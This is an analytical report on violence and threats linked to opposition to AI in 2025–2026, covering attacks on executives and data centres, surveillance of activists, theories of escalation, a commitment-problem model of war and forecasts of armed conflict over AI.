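| 6–7 April 2026 | Attacks on a research centre in Italy and electrical facilities in France | Property damage | Stated: the use of technology in war |
| 10 April 2026 | Firebomb thrown at Altman's home | Violence against a person | Alleged: fear of human extinction from AI |
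| September 2026 | Vandalism at an AI institute and an AI company in Montreal | Property damage | Unknown, though the graffiti attacked AI |

### The attacks on two homes

Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old Texas man of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail and then going to OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. The attack on the home caused a small fire and injured nobody, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). Police say the man was carrying a document that contained threats against Altman and a warning about "our impending extinction".

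He faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and a judge ordered him held until trial, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. He pleaded not guilty to those charges in May. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, where prosecutors would have to show they had enough evidence for a trial. Federal prosecutors have also charged him with firearms and explosives offences, and those charges were still pending in July.

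A public defender said prosecutors had overcharged the case and called it "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The same lawyer said in July that the man had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Psychosis could explain why he became violent, and the public argument about AI could explain why he chose that target. But if the defence is right, the case is weaker evidence that ordinary worry about AI can lead to violence.

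It is also uncertain whether the attacker acted alone. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to request a late checkout two days before the attack. The call alone is very weak evidence of a conspiracy.

In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 bullets into the councillor's house and left a note that read "no data centers", according to The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026). If the note is genuine, the shooting was about data centres but not necessarily about AI, because the attacker could have had the same local complaints as most other opponents of data centres. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that the courts have not yet decided either case and that two incidents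 do not amount to a movement.

### Sabotage with several motives

Anarchist groups claimed responsibility for the European sabotage in the table. According to Lubrano (2026), *War Against Technology*, the group behind the French arson accused the data centre's owner of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide. The Berlin saboteurs, the Vulkangruppe, said they wanted to disrupt the fossil fuel industry and AI's "power-thirsty" data centres.

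AI may have had little influence on whether these attacks happened. The Vulkangruppe has been active since 2011 and has carried out at least 13 attacks, many of them before the current AI boom. It might have attacked the power supply in January 2026 anyway and given another reason. The attacks would be stronger evidence of a new, AI-driven form of violence if people with no history of sabotage had carried them out.

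Other attacks in 2025 had even weaker links to AI. Saboteurs cut power to about 160,000 homes during the Cannes Film Festival, and said they were also targeting "technological factories" nearby. Attackers damaged Tesla dealerships in several European cities after anarchists called for a campaign against the company as a symbol of surveillance and false environmentalism. At the time, many people were also protesting lawfully against Elon Musk's role in the US government. In Nepal, demonstrators burned a data centre during wider unrest over corruption and unemployment, but The Soufan Center (2025) notes that it was not an AI facility.

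The Montreal vandals chose targets clearly connected with AI. Police said about ten people had smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, a leading AI research institute. Another target was a nearby group of offices belonging to an AI company. Police described only broken windows and graffiti, though Wilkins (2026) calls this a ransacking in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti*. One slogan called for burning data centres. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions.

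Wilkins presents the vandalism as a response to officials who ignore public concern about AI. That may be right, but a slogan does not show whether the vandals were worried about extinction, jobs, surveillance or something else.

### How serious are the threats?

The Soufan Center, a security research organisation, examined social media posts against AI and found that a small but growing number were violent. The violent posts most often threatened to sabotage data centres. Some of the most threatening language concerned local decisions about where to build them, and campaigners often directed abuse at local officials.

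The Soufan Center does not list individual threats against officials or count them separately. Local politicians receive threats over many issues, and without figures for each issue we can't tell whether a councillor who approves a data centre faces more danger than one who closes a school.

The Counter Extremism Project suggests looking for a specific target, surveillance of that target, the ability to carry out an attack, and movement towards action. A post saying data centres should burn usually has none of these features, but a threat against a named official who lives nearby may have several. Police have to take such threats against officials seriously even if most people who make them never act.

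In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after learning that someone associated with StopAI might want to harm them. StopAI said it had itself warned the police and AI companies about the person, and that it remained committed to nonviolence. The warning shows that an activist group can sometimes spot danger before outsiders do, since its members know each other.

Official warnings should not count as attacks. OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026) classifies such warnings as hazards rather than incidents because they concern violence that might happen. A list of attacks that included police warnings would grow whenever police became more worried, even if no attacks occurred.

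### Why the counts differ

McCabe (2026) considers the violence so far alongside the history of how new terrorist causes emerge, in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Any such assessment depends on what counts as violence over AI. Lubrano's timeline has seven incidents between November 2025 and April 2026, while The Soufan Center describes two in the United States over the month before its May report. Both can be correct, because Lubrano includes incidents in Europe, an alleged plot and attacks on technology in general.

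The table below applies successively broader definitions to attacks in 2026. It leaves out threats and the alleged plot in Rome.

| Definition | Attacks added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The target develops or researches AI | Altman's home, Montreal | 2 |
| Also includes attacks over data centres | Indianapolis | 3 |
| Also includes sabotage for which AI was one of several stated reasons | Berlin | 4 |
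| Also includes attacks on technology used in war | Italy, France | 6 |

On a generous reading, four of these attacks count towards the forecast of scattered violence. That would provisionally put 2026 past the forecast's threshold of three.

However, two of the four cases are doubtful. The Indianapolis attacker may have objected only to a local building, and the Vulkangruppe may count as an organisation, while the forecast excludes attacks by organisations. Without these two cases the total would be two, and the Altman case is still provisional.

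These numbers are small compared with those for other political violence. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) identified 74 attacks and disrupted plots linked to extremist movements, online radicalisation or personal grievances. According to a summary by WaterISAC, a security network for water utilities, 39 were attacks and 35 were plots, and 50 people were killed and 162 injured. The two attacks on homes in the United States in April 2026 equal about 5 percent of the 39 attacks in 2025, though ISD might not count them the same way.

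ISD counted about four times as many deaths in 2025 as in 2024. If Americans are becoming more willing to attack people over many kinds of grievances, some violence over AI would be likely even if the dispute over AI had not become more bitter.

Researchers could easily be missing attacks, too. Lubrano notes that no comprehensive database of anti-technology violence exists, and that existing databases often file it under other headings, such as anarchism or environmentalism. Even Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, is often listed as an environmentalist. But the lack of comprehensive data also makes it difficult to support Lubrano's claim that anti-technology violence is escalating. Attacks since the Altman attack have received more attention, and a list based on news reports can grow because journalists have started to look for a connection with AI.

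### One ideology or several?

Lubrano, who studies political violence at the University of Bath, treats anti-technology extremism as a set of ideas that people can attach to different ideologies. Its followers see technology as a single "mega-machine" that reduces people to cogs, and they want to destroy it. They believe it threatens people's material security, sense of what it means to be human, and survival.

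Lubrano finds these ideas in three main movements:

- **Insurrectionary anarchists** think technology helps the state and a technological elite to watch and control people.
- **Eco-extremists** attack technology and the people who develop it in defence of wild nature, and have been most active in Latin America.
- **Eco-fascists** combine far-right politics with a belief that modern society is destroying nature, and some have attacked communications equipment.

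AI has become a focus for all of them partly because it raises many different fears. Lubrano's *A Silent Escalation* (2026) argues that it brings up questions about inequality, the power of institutions and people's personal lives at once. AI is also a visible symbol of rapid technological change, which gives people who already hate technology a reason to target it.

This explains why a left-wing anarchist and a far-right environmentalist might attack similar targets without sharing an organisation or a political programme. It also means a government could miss some attackers if it searched only one end of the political spectrum.

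GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) distinguishes extremists whose final goal is to destroy technology, or one technology such as AI, from those who use hostility to technology to support another goal, such as overthrowing the state. The Berlin and Montreal attacks could look similar in a database even if the attackers had quite different goals.

The account fits the two American attacks less well. Lubrano includes them as cases of people without ties to a particular ideology, but defines anti-technology extremism by its aim of eradicating technology. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone may have no objection to other technology, and someone who shoots at a house over a data centre may only want the data centre built elsewhere. Calling both anti-technology extremists may hide their reasons and make scattered grievances look like one movement.

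### Does fear of technology make people support violence?

A 2026 study in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence*, which GNET quotes, found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. A robust association persists when researchers change how they analyse the data, but it may be small.

The finding does not show that fear of technology causes support for violence. Someone who distrusts every powerful institution might fear technology companies and also approve of violence against the government. People who already approve of violence might also take up opposition to technology as a cause. Researchers could test these explanations by following the same people over time to see which attitude changes first, or by running an experiment to see whether reducing fear of technology also reduces support for violence.

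Supporting violence is also very different from intending to commit it. A survey respondent who says violence is sometimes justified may be thinking of a foreign dictatorship or an issue unrelated to technology. Sean Westwood and colleagues showed in 2022 that vague questions and inattentive respondents can greatly inflate estimates of Americans' support for political violence.

An example with invented numbers shows how far support for violence could exceed actual attacks. Suppose half of America's roughly 270 million adults fear technology, and 4 percent of them support political violence, compared with 2 percent of other adults. Then 5.4 million people would both fear technology and support political violence, yet only a handful of people have attacked anyone or anything over AI. A police force that treated fear of technology as a warning sign would investigate millions of harmless people.

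### How have both sides responded?

The best-known opposition groups rejected the attack on Altman immediately. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had "no place in the conversation about the future of AI". PauseAI also condemned the attack, and The Soufan Center reports that many other groups critical of AI distanced themselves from it and from violence in general.

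The suspect had joined PauseAI's online forum about two years earlier. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and had posted 34 messages, none of which contained an explicit call for violence, though one was flagged as ambiguous. That is about one message every three weeks, which suggests he was interested in the group but not closely involved.

These groups had practical as well as moral reasons to condemn the attack. A campaign that needs votes in Congress would lose support if people associated it with firebombs. Their statements may help keep their supporters peaceful, but the groups have no authority over anarchist cells. Some social media users praised the attacker, although The Soufan Center found far fewer supportive messages than after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024.

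In a fairly conciliatory blog post hours after the attack, Altman called fear about AI justified and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics. Lubrano and the terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage have since warned in The National (2026) against treating organised opposition to data centres as extremism, a mistake that could affect both police monitoring and policy.

The published lists contain no attacks by supporters of AI on its opponents. This is weak evidence of peaceful intentions, because researchers compiled the lists to track violence against technology and would probably have left out attacks on opponents of AI. Wilkins reports that police have arrested scores of people after protests or confrontations at local meetings about data centres, but these arrests are not attacks by accelerationists. Accelerationists also have less reason to use violence for now, because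 companies will keep developing AI unless someone stops them. A government ban on advanced AI would be a much better test of whether accelerationists would remain peaceful.

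## What makes such conflicts escalate?

Research on protest and civil war suggests several reasons why political conflicts turn violent. People may lose hope of winning by legal means, or police may treat peaceful protesters as enemies. Rival groups may compete inside a shrinking movement. Many people in one place may suddenly lose their livelihoods, or activists may come to believe that everyone's survival is at stake. That belief about survival is the cause most clearly present in the dispute over AI, and it has led to very little violence so far. War would require much more, because neither faction has an army or a territory.

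### Do opponents of AI have legal ways to win?

People accept a political defeat more easily if they expect another chance to win. The history of nuclear power gives this some support. Kitschelt linked closed political systems to confrontation, and Rucht found that governments that talked to opponents early and made concessions avoided the worst escalation. But cause and effect may partly run the other way, since a government is more likely to repress a movement that is already violent.

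The terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argues that AI could make people feel shut out even in democracies. Part of the argument is that societies usually absorb a new technology through labour laws, welfare, courts and schools, which take years to change. If AI harms people faster than these institutions can respond, those people may conclude, sometimes correctly, that they have no legal remedy.

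Veilleux-Lepage also describes an accountability gap, which arises when AI harms someone and nobody can identify the person responsible. A worker may lose a job to an automated system although no executive singled that worker out. An algorithm may deny someone benefits because of choices its designers made months earlier without knowing anything about the claimant. Veilleux-Lepage expects some people in this position to blame whoever is most visible, such as a chief executive or a councillor who approved a data centre.

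Grievances about AI can come from the economy, from governments that use AI for surveillance and war or fail to regulate it, and from personal life, for example when a chatbot harms a relative. They can also build on one another. Someone who loses a job may feel abandoned by the state and then humiliated.

This account explains why so many different people might be angry about AI, but not why so few of them attack anyone. Veilleux-Lepage raises this objection and replies that grievance is necessary for violence but not sufficient. That is reasonable, but police and forecasters can't work out whom to worry about from a condition that hundreds of millions of people meet. Veilleux-Lepage offers a framework for research and does not claim to predict how much violence there will be.

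American opponents of data centres still have many legal ways to win, as the local bans and the November ballot measures showed. Veilleux-Lepage said at an event covered by The National that New York's pause on new data centres helps narrow the accountability gap, because the state will study the centres' effects and publish its findings. He said technology executives too often treat such rules as a concession to extremists.

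People who want to stop the development of frontier AI have fewer legal options, because training a model needs no local approval and the Trump administration opposes state AI laws. If courts struck down those laws and Congress did not replace them, the argument that legal political action is useless would become more persuasive. Legal options do not prevent all violence, though. Someone shot at the Indianapolis councillor's home while residents were lawfully protesting against the same project.

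### Can policing make things worse?

Police violence can convince protesters that the state is their enemy, and it can draw in people who knew the victims. On 2 June 1967, a policeman in West Berlin shot dead an unarmed student, Benno Ohnesorg, during a protest. An armed group that formed a few years later called itself the 2 June Movement after the date of the shooting.

Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte (2009) tested this idea by estimating how the risk of a new attack changed after each of six British measures against political violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. Only a large military operation in 1972 showed signs of deterring attacks, and the evidence overall supported backlash more than deterrence. But harsh measures don't always increase violence. Jason Lyall (2009) compared Chechen villages that Russian forces had shelled with similar villages that they had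 not, and found that insurgent attacks fell in the shelled ones, though no democracy could defend such a method.

Police in rich democracies have not used comparable force against critics of AI, and the main concern so far is surveillance. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a confidential bulletin issued in December 2025 by a fusion centre in Philadelphia, an office where police agencies share intelligence. The centre warned that violent extremists, from white supremacists to anarchists, were probably interested in attacking data centres. Police forces across the country received the bulletin.

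The bulletin stated that the centre had no specific information about a plan to attack data centres in the area. Its evidence included a social media user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, but also a Facebook meme and references to the revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. Its indicators of risk included "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning speech and protest that the US Constitution protects.

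The general warning was reasonable, since saboteurs in France had set fire to the building site of an AI data centre the month before. But the indicator was unreasonable, because nearly everyone it identifies will be harmless. Pennsylvania had made a similar mistake before. In 2010 the governor apologised because the state had paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

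Private firms are again selling such reports. Boguslaw (2026) describes three firms that monitor critics of data centres. One of them, Liferaft, looks for a shift "from personal frustration to coordinated rhetoric" as a sign that a movement is organising, but lawful movements organise that way too. Boguslaw argues that a peaceful march past AI companies' offices in San Francisco would meet all three firms' criteria.

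Anthropic's monitoring has drawn similar criticism. Boguslaw reports that the company is building an extensive system to track activists who oppose rapid AI development. One of its security managers said in a podcast that a contractor had warned the company that a protest would start an hour early, which let it take an executive into a hotel by another entrance. A job advertisement for an intelligence specialist listed "activism" among the threats to investigate, alongside terrorism and crime.

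Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. In July it had told the Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" to notice early when someone is becoming more dangerous. According to the summary of *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026), a Turkish article on Boguslaw's report, the company rejects the allegations.

Boguslaw's evidence shows that Anthropic watches for protests near its staff and tracks people it considers threatening, but not that it keeps files on individual peaceful campaigners. Moving an executive away from a crowd is ordinary security work and leaves the protesters free to protest. The job advertisement is harder to defend because it lists a lawful activity alongside terrorism, much as the Philadelphia bulletin did.

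One case shows why companies report people who may be harmless. A user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights". Anthropic called the police but, citing its policy, refused to show them the messages. The man later said he had been joking, and the police did not arrest him. The law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, had some sympathy for the company, which could be liable if it stayed silent and someone then committed a crime. But he said that as AI companies become more hated, they face more pressure to report people who should not be targets. Anthropic made this problem worse by withholding the messages, because the police could not judge the threat for themselves.

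The authorities can save lives by preventing attacks. According to the US Justice Department, they foiled a planned attack on a public event in June 2026, and one of several alleged motives was opposition to AI data centres. A specific threat against a named person justifies an investigation, but a protest doesn't. Activists are also less likely to warn the police about a dangerous associate, as StopAI did in 2025, if general surveillance of protesters makes them think the police regard all of them as suspects.

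### Competition in a shrinking movement

Italy had a large wave of strikes and student protests in the late 1960s, most of them peaceful. Donatella della Porta and Sidney Tarrow found in *Unwanted Children* (1986) that violence became a larger part of the protests as mass participation declined. Many supporters had stopped protesting, and others had joined parties and unions. The remaining groups competed for a smaller pool of committed activists, and some used more extreme tactics to stand out.

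Della Porta's later work on underground groups describes how a group that goes into hiding can come to depend on a few trusted members and lose touch with people who might disagree with it. It then spends more and more of its effort protecting itself, its members find it harder to leave, and its original political goal may matter less and less.

AI protesters have already split over tactics. PauseAI says StopAI's founders left PauseAI because its leaders would not let them take illegal direct action, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. StopAI has since criticised others in the safety movement, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also wants AI development to stop. One StopAI protester went on stage at a conference of effective altruists, whose movement funds much AI safety work, and called a speaker with a role at Anthropic a murderer.

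A split like the one between PauseAI and StopAI can lower the risk of escalation in one group and raise it in the other. PauseAI's ban on illegal action keeps its own members within the law, but people who reject the ban end up in a smaller group with fewer moderates to restrain them. StopAI has nevertheless remained committed to nonviolence.

The other half of della Porta's explanation is a decline in mass participation. That has not happened, since opposition to data centres was still growing in 2026. The risk of escalation would rise if the movement began to shrink, which success could cause as easily as defeat. A law that satisfied most of the movement's supporters would lead the moderates to stop participating, leaving those who want a permanent ban.

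### Sudden, concentrated losses

Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) found that when world coffee prices fell in the late 1990s, violence in Colombia rose more in the places that grew more coffee. They attribute this to lower wages on coffee farms, which made it cheaper for armed groups to recruit. The English machine breakers of 1830 also rioted more where displaced labourers had little chance of finding other work.

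Colombia was already at war, and most English labourers could not vote, so American factory towns that lost jobs to Chinese imports are a closer comparison for AI. Job losses there changed how people voted but did not lead to an armed movement.

AI has not yet caused such concentrated losses. Veilleux-Lepage's closest example of violence by an aggrieved worker is an alleged arson in April 2026, of which prosecutors accuse a California warehouse employee. The messages prosecutors cite were about low pay and did not mention AI. The case may show that some workers are angry enough to commit serious crimes, but it is not evidence that AI caused their anger.

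People may also react to losses that haven't happened yet. The National reports that Veilleux-Lepage blames technology executives for describing huge disruption from AI as inevitable, which can make vulnerable people desperate. If an executive does expect mass unemployment, keeping quiet isn't a solution, because workers need time to prepare. A warning that comes with a credible plan for the people affected would probably do less harm than a warning that nothing can be done.

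If AI eliminated many jobs within a year or two, unrest would become more likely. Unemployment pay and retraining would reduce the danger, and so would a real chance to vote for a party that promised to help.

### Does fear of extinction justify violence?

Some critics of AI safety advocates say the advocates' beliefs logically lead to violence. They argue that if a few people are about to cause everyone's death and no government will stop them, then using force against them looks like defence of others, which most legal systems allow. De Garis attributes the same reasoning to the Terrans, who oppose building machines that surpass people. In his account, they would kill a few million of their opponents if that saved billions of people.

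Veilleux-Lepage adds that an attacker would not need to distort what safety advocates say. Respected scientists and the heads of AI companies have said that AI could end humanity. The attacker would only have to add the belief that legal politics has failed.

Most safety advocates reply that violence would not work. Several companies in more than one country can build advanced AI, so an attack on one person or building would not stop it. An international agreement might, but it would need broad public support and governments willing to enforce it. Violence would make that support harder to win by associating the cause with terrorism. In a study of 28 groups on the US list of foreign terrorist organisations, Max Abrahms (2006) found that they had achieved only 7 percent of their policy goals. Those groups wanted very different things from safety advocates, but their record gives little reason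 to think that terror changes policy.

High stakes magnify the harm an attack might do as well as the benefit, so they do not strengthen the case for violence. If an attack made a treaty even slightly less likely, anyone who justified it by the billions of lives at stake would have to count those lives against it. Individuals are also badly placed to judge the effect. If thousands of people each estimate whether an attack would help, the person most likely to act is the one who most overestimates the benefit.

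In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky argued that governments should be willing to destroy a data centre that violated an international ban. Critics point out that this is support for force, but he proposed that states use it to enforce a treaty. Someone can consistently support armed police and oppose vigilantes. The proposal carries its own risk of war between states, especially if a nuclear power has not signed the treaty.

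The practical reply depends on facts about what works, so it may not persuade someone who has decided that a treaty is hopeless. Safety organisations therefore have good reason to state the moral rule against killing as well, since it holds regardless of such predictions.

Experience suggests that very few people who believe a mass killing is under way respond with violence. Many Americans regard abortion as the killing of hundreds of thousands of children every year, yet the National Abortion Federation, which represents abortion providers, has counted 11 murders by opponents of abortion since 1977. A tiny violent minority can still terrorise a profession. So far, few people who fear extinction from AI seem to have turned to violence either. More than a quarter of registered voters told Jain's pollsters that AI was likely to cause human extinction, while prosecutors have accused one person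 of attacking an AI executive's home for that reason.

### De Garis's argument for war

De Garis expects the fear of extinction to lead to a war between organised factions. The argument has six steps:

1. Companies sell more intelligent machines every year. The industry becomes the world's largest, and rival armies depend on it too, so nobody can easily stop it.
2. People start to ask whether machines should be allowed to surpass them, and political parties form around the answers.
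3. As the machines approach human intelligence, alarm turns to panic. Opponents assassinate company leaders and sabotage factories.
4. The Terrans realise that they can't wait, because superintelligent machines and enhanced humans would easily defeat them. They seize power from a world government and start to kill the builders.
5. The builders, or Cosmists, have foreseen this and armed themselves, so they strike back.
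6. Late-21st-century weapons kill billions of people.

The early steps in de Garis's scenario partly match what has happened, since large companies are competing to build AI and opponents have organised. But political parties usually give people an alternative to violence, and de Garis doesn't explain why these parties would lead to assassinations instead. The fourth step requires a world government, which nobody is building, though de Garis expected one by the middle of the century.

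The projected death toll comes from extending a graph of the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars to the end of this century. Three conflicts are too few to establish a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed as many people as the Second World War. Weapons have become more destructive, but this has also made governments more afraid to use them.

The fourth step of the argument is the most serious because it does not depend on panic or hatred. Calm people might also attack if they expected to be helpless later.

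### War as a commitment problem

Two sides can usually find a deal that both prefer to war, because war destroys things they could have shared. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) explained that they may fight anyway because of a commitment problem. If one side is growing stronger, it may promise to treat the other well in future, but nothing will make it keep that promise once it is stronger. The other side knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

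A simple version has two periods, now and later, and two sides that want control over AI. Full control is worth 1 in each period. Four other quantities describe the choice of the declining side, the one that is losing strength:

- p is its chance of winning a war now.
- p′ is its chance of winning a war later, when the other side is stronger.
- c is what a war would cost it, in the same units as control.
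- d is the weight it gives to the later period. If d is 1, the future matters as much as the present.

If the declining side fights now and wins, it has control in both periods, which is worth 1 + d. It wins with probability p, and fighting reduces its payoff by c whether or not it wins, so fighting now is worth p(1 + d) − c.

If it waits, the best possible offer today is full control for one period, worth 1. Later it could get p′ − c by fighting, so the stronger side has no reason to offer it more than that. From today's point of view, that later share is worth d(p′ − c). Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d(p′ − c), and the declining side fights if

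p(1 + d) − c > 1 + d(p′ − c).

| | Large loss of strength | Small loss of strength |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning now (p) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of winning later (p′) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Cost of war (c) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight on the future (d) | 1 | 1 |
| Value of fighting now | 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Highest value of waiting | 1 + (0.2 − 0.1) = 1.1 | 1 + (0.4 − 0.1) = 1.3 |
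| Decision | Fights | Does not fight |

If the side that is losing power expects to lose nearly everything later, even total surrender by the other side today would not prevent a war.

Rearranging the condition shows what matters most:

d(p − p′) > (1 − p) + c(1 − d).

The left side is the expected loss of strength, weighted by how much the future matters. The right side is the chance of losing a war today, plus a term for bearing the cost of war sooner. When d is 1, that term disappears and the cost of war makes no difference, because the declining side bears it either by fighting now or by accepting a worse offer later. So the prospect of a terrible war does not guarantee peace.

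Fear of extinction would raise d, the weight on the later period, because that period would stand for the whole human future. Suppose a side has a 20 percent chance of winning now and a 10 percent chance later, and c, the cost of fighting, is still 0.1. If d is 1, fighting is worth 0.3 and waiting is worth up to 1, so the side waits. If d is 20, fighting is worth 4.1 and waiting is still worth at most 1, so it fights. But if its chance of winning now were 1 percent, fighting would be worth only 0.11, and it would wait even with d at 20.

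De Garis's Terrans fit the model well. In his scenario, they have a fair chance of winning now and almost none later, and they think everything is at stake, so war is a logical result.

### Why real factions fit the model badly

Fearon's model describes two united sides with armies and no authority above them to enforce a deal. That fits two hostile countries fairly well, but the factions in the AI dispute live under governments, which changes the calculation in several ways.

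**A government can enforce promises.** If a law limits the training of advanced AI, courts and inspectors can make companies obey it even after they become richer, so the other side does not have to trust the companies. But a later government could repeal the law, or the companies could gain too much influence over the inspectors. Independent inspectors and laws that are hard to repeal would reduce the commitment problem as well as the risk from AI.

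Safety advocates who took up arms would have to defeat the state's police and army, not just a company's security guards. Their chance of winning would be close to zero, so the model predicts that they would not fight even if they expected to lose everything.

An armed group that destroyed every AI company in one country would leave other countries free to continue developing AI. Its victory would therefore be worth much less than the 1 + d in the model, which assumes that the winner keeps control in both periods.

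**It is unclear which side is declining.** AI companies are getting richer and their systems more capable, but public opinion has moved against them. If voters continue to turn against AI, accelerationists may have more to lose by waiting. They could respond by lobbying or moving abroad, which would harm them far less than a war.

Factions also consist of individuals, and each one who fights would risk death or prison for a benefit that everyone shares. A campaign group, unlike an army, can't force its members to fight. Someone who attacks alone may not be weighing risks and benefits at all, so the model does little to explain lone attacks, which are the kind of violence that has actually occurred.

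A commitment problem can cause a civil war when the sides have the means to fight, as they did in the American Civil War. Southern leaders feared that free states would eventually outvote them on slavery. In March 1861 Congress approved a constitutional amendment to protect slavery permanently in the states that had it, and Abraham Lincoln said he had no objection. The seven states that had already left the Union did not return, because they did not trust the promise. They also had governments, militias and territory with which to fight. The AI factions have none of these, but the danger would be much greater if state governments or parts of the armed forces took opposite sides.

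The model fits rival countries better. A government that expected AI to give its rival a decisive military advantage would have an army and no higher authority to appeal to. De Garis also expected rivalry between the United States and China to drive the building of intelligent machines. But a war between them over AI would not be a war between the technology's supporters and opponents.

### How often do rich countries have civil wars?

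In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), Fearon and David Laitin studied 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. They counted only conflicts that killed at least 1,000 people, including at least 100 on each side. With other conditions at typical levels, a country at the 10th percentile of income had an 18 percent chance of a new civil war within ten years. The chance was 11 percent at the median and 1 percent at the 90th percentile.

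Fearon and Laitin argue that income predicts civil war mostly because it reflects the strength of the state. Poor countries tend to have weak police and bad roads, so a small band of rebels can survive in the countryside. Once they accounted for income, countries with more ethnic or religious diversity were no more likely to have a civil war. Diversity was therefore a worse predictor than conditions that help rebels avoid defeat. Poverty could also cause war in other ways, for example by making recruits cheaper, and the study can't fully separate these explanations.

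The result makes a war over AI in the United States very unlikely, however bitter the argument becomes. Such a war can't be ruled out, since about 3,500 people died in three decades of conflict in Northern Ireland, which is part of a rich democracy. But the armed groups there could rely on segregated neighbourhoods and a long tradition of armed struggle, and republicans could also retreat across a border.

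These figures also give a rough starting point for a forecast. If 30 rich countries each had an independent 1 percent chance of civil war in a decade, the chance of at least one civil war, over any issue, would be about 26 percent. None of the 127 wars was about whether to develop a technology, so the true share of such wars is unlikely to be above about 2.4 percent. Multiplying 26 percent by 2.4 percent gives a chance of at most about 0.6 percent per decade that at least one of these countries has a civil war over whether to develop a technology.

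That number should be adjusted down because many rich countries are now far richer than the one in Fearon and Laitin's estimate. It should also be adjusted up because the forecast of armed conflict over AI requires only 25 deaths in a year, instead of 1,000 in total, and covers poorer countries too. In those countries, an existing armed group could take up opposition to AI, as ETA took up opposition to a nuclear plant. That is more plausible than safety advocates or accelerationists forming a new armed group, although ETA's campaign against the plant killed far too few people to meet the threshold.

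## How likely is each outcome?

Partisan sorting and scattered violence are each more likely than not by the end of 2028. A durable cleavage by 2036 has about a 7 percent chance, and organised armed conflict about 0.5 percent. These numbers are judgements, and the arithmetic behind them is mostly useful for showing which assumptions matter.

### Four methods and their weaknesses

One of the six earlier conflicts over technology helped to create a party that later governed a large country, which gives a starting base rate of 17 percent. Adding 18 forgotten controversies that produced no such party would cut the rate to about 4 percent, so the choice of cases can affect the forecast more than all the later arithmetic.

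For an outcome that has never happened, a forecaster can multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. Each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. People often forget this and rate the later steps as too unlikely. Adding steps also lowers the result even when each step is likely. Ten steps with a 90 percent chance each have a combined probability of about 35 percent. The result also covers only one route to the outcome, and there may be others.

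Leading indicators are signs that tend to appear before the outcome. For violence over data centres, they include threats against officials and arrests at public meetings. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes both. Another is the loss of legal ways to object. Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* reports that some councils have stopped taking public comment.

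Warning signs such as threats produce many false alarms when the outcome is rare. Suppose 1,000 towns argue over a data centre and 20 of them see a serious attack (the numbers are invented). If officials receive threats in 80 percent of those 20 towns and in 20 percent of the rest, 212 towns have threats and 16 of those see an attack. The chance of an attack is therefore about 8 percent in towns with threats, compared with 2 percent overall, but more than nine in ten towns with threats see no attack.

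Forecasting platforms and expert panels combine many people's estimates, which cancels out some individual errors but can't make up for a vague question or a subject nobody has relevant experience with. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts and found that simple extrapolation was often more accurate than the experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median forecaster with a strong general record put it at about 0.4 percent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

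### Can researchers forecast armed conflict?

The best-known public system is ViEWS, the Violence Early-Warning System, which forecasts deaths in armed conflict month by month. It uses Uppsala data, which is also the source of the 25-death threshold for armed conflict over AI.

ViEWS has the most difficulty predicting violence in places that have had little of it, which is where people most need a warning. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) explains that severe tension can take a long time to turn into open violence, so the best single guess for these places tends to stay near zero. If war broke out in one of 100 peaceful countries, a system that predicted peace in all of them would be right 99 percent of the time but miss the only war.

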